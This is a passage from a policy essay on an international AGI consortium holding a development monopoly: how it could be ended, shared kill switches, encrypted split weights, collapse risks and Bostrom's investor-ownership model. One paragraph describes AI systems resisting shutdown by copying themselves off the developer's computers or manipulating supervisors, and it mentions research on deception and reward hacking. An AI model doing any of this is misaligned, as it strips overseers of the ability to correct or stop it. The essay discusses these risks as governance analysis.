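MacAskill and Hadshar counter that the members would check one another. They suppose that any one democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocratic control. If four leaders all had to want it, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This calculation assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but all of them would face the same temptation at the same moment. It also does not fit Forethought's draft, under which the United States alone could pass any decision that does not need a two-thirds majority.

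### Who knows whether the danger has passed

The consortium's members would have to judge whether the danger that justified the monopoly was over, but the consortium itself would hold most of the evidence. This problem is old and doesn't depend on advances in AI. The French interior ministry wrote the reports on the police powers it wanted to keep. Belfield blames secrecy for some Cold War panics, such as the American fear of falling behind the Soviet Union in bombers and missiles.

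The ban would make the problem worse, because outsiders could not legally build the systems they needed to study. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that the consortium vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers in member countries. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. A false alarm would therefore be hard to spot, because a consortium could write the same report whether it honestly thought the problem unsolved or was protecting its budget. Finke warns that some parties might spend money to keep an agreement in place after safe development had become possible, and that companies would work just as hard to end it early.

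Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An exclusive developer could share its systems, but governments could not buy from several independent suppliers if there were only one developer.

### Persuasion, force and the aims of AI systems

The East India Company campaigned hard against Fox's bill in 1783 and still needed the king's help to defeat it. An AGI consortium might argue its case better than any company could. AI can already change people's minds, sometimes more effectively than human persuaders, but nobody has shown that an institution could use this ability to keep public support for decades. Its opponents would have persuasive AI too, though perhaps only models below the legal limit.

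Force could also make a project harder to end, though this is a more distant prospect. The East India Company's army conquered territory that ministers then did not want to run without the Company. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that could raise an army very quickly, or disarm other powers without bloodshed, and they call this speculative. Under some plans, one member would guard the project from the start. Belfield would put a joint project's computers in the United States, protected by the American national security services. Other members that wanted to close the project would then have to persuade the United States rather than the project's managers.

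The last possibility, that the AI systems might resist being shut down, has no historical counterpart. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a powerful model might copy itself out of the developer's computers or manipulate the people who supervise it. Researchers already study milder problems, such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Deceiving testers is still far from keeping an institution alive. A system that could do that would make the treaty's end date irrelevant. But this danger exists with any developer, and reducing it is the main reason to have a consortium.

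### What the members would still control

For a long time, a consortium would need things that only its members could supply. Belfield notes that many steps in the production of advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, several of them in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. These countries could withhold supplies, or even try to build a joint project without the United States, although Belfield thinks the East Asian ones would hesitate because they rely on American defence. Their leverage would shrink as the project's stock of chips grew. Forethought's Intelsat study similarly suggests that the United States may need its allies less once it owns enough chips to develop AGI.

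Each member would also enforce the ban on its own territory. The monopoly would end if the United States stopped enforcing it, much as President Reagan's 1984 decision opened the satellite market to Intelsat's competitors, while a small country that stopped would change little. The consortium could therefore be fairly easy for the United States to end but very hard for the other members to end.

To correct this imbalance, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The draft treaty includes neither measure.

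*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a way for countries to share control of such a switch. Each member country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. This would work like an expiry clause, with each message renewing that country's consent.

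The project would be much harder to stop if shutting down the machines took several refusals instead of one. Suppose that each of nine countries had a 5 per cent chance of refusing in a given year, independently of the others. If any one refusal could stop the project, there would be a 37 per cent chance of a shutdown every year (1 − 0.95⁹). If it took six, the chance would be about one in a million. The second figure is much too low for a real crisis, because the members' opinions would move together. But a higher threshold that kept one nervous member from stopping the project would also let it continue when several were worried, and whoever guards a data centre could try to disconnect the shutdown switch.

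Rivals are also close behind for now. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, usually trailed the best closed ones by more than six months, though some were only three months behind in certain abilities. These small gaps suggest that nobody has an unbeatable lead today. But they arose while everyone was free to train large models, so they are a poor guide to the gap after ten years of a ban.

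### The risk of an early collapse

Judging by the records of older organizations, an AGI consortium might end early. Security organizations have been more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, and organizations with few members have been less likely to survive than those with many. A consortium of nine countries with a dominant member would resemble the Warsaw Pact in its membership. If it had a large staff, its odds of surviving would be better. No organization in those records had an exclusive right to a technology this important, so these rates are only a starting point.

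Governments may never create a consortium that shuts out all rivals. Bostrom thinks it very doubtful that the political will to do so exists. If governments did create one, a change of government in Washington or a dispute over costs could break it up within a few years, before it had earned any profits that could help it survive.

The project's models would still exist after a collapse. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it has a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. If the members then fell out, the countries that held the computers and the weights would have the best chance of using those larger models. A known end date brings a similar danger. Finke notes that companies confident that an agreement would lapse could spend its last months preparing to race. They would not need long, since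 the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months.

A consortium could therefore be too easy to end in its first years and too hard to end later. Forethought's deadline could come as late as five years after AGI, when the project would already have the income, automated staff and military power forecast for it, if those forecasts were right. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead have the project's leaders plan for its end from the beginning, keep the option of abandoning AGI, and make a positive case for safety at each checkpoint before moving on. Without that case the project would stop by default, so people outside it would not have to win a vote to stop it.

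### Many owners, or many developers

Bostrom proposes a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors worldwide, including rival governments, could buy shares. The model does not need a legal monopoly. He intends it for the period before superintelligence and expects people to need new forms of government after that.

Bostrom's plan depends on influential people in many countries owning shares, so that they will oppose any government that tries to seize a company. Companies could also place data centres and legal rights abroad to make seizure harder. The host government could still halt dangerous work, but shareholders recruited to resist an unjustified seizure would probably also resist a justified closure.

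Control might also be less widely spread than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If investors held 99 per cent of a company's shares, at one vote each, and its founders held the other 1 per cent, at 1,000 votes each, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes.

If there were several competing companies, closing any one of them would matter less, and competition would leave shareholders with smaller profits to defend. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With only one, the government could refuse to license any others and press other countries to ban its rivals, which would restore an exclusive right that private investors around the world had paid for.

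Forethought's series also describes a much shorter arrangement, an international convention that would begin when AI passed agreed thresholds of ability. The United States would pause its most advanced development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Nobody would hold an exclusive right, and few people would come to depend on a one-month pause. A month may also be too short to reach any agreement, since Intelsat's members took more than two years to settle permanent terms for a satellite network.
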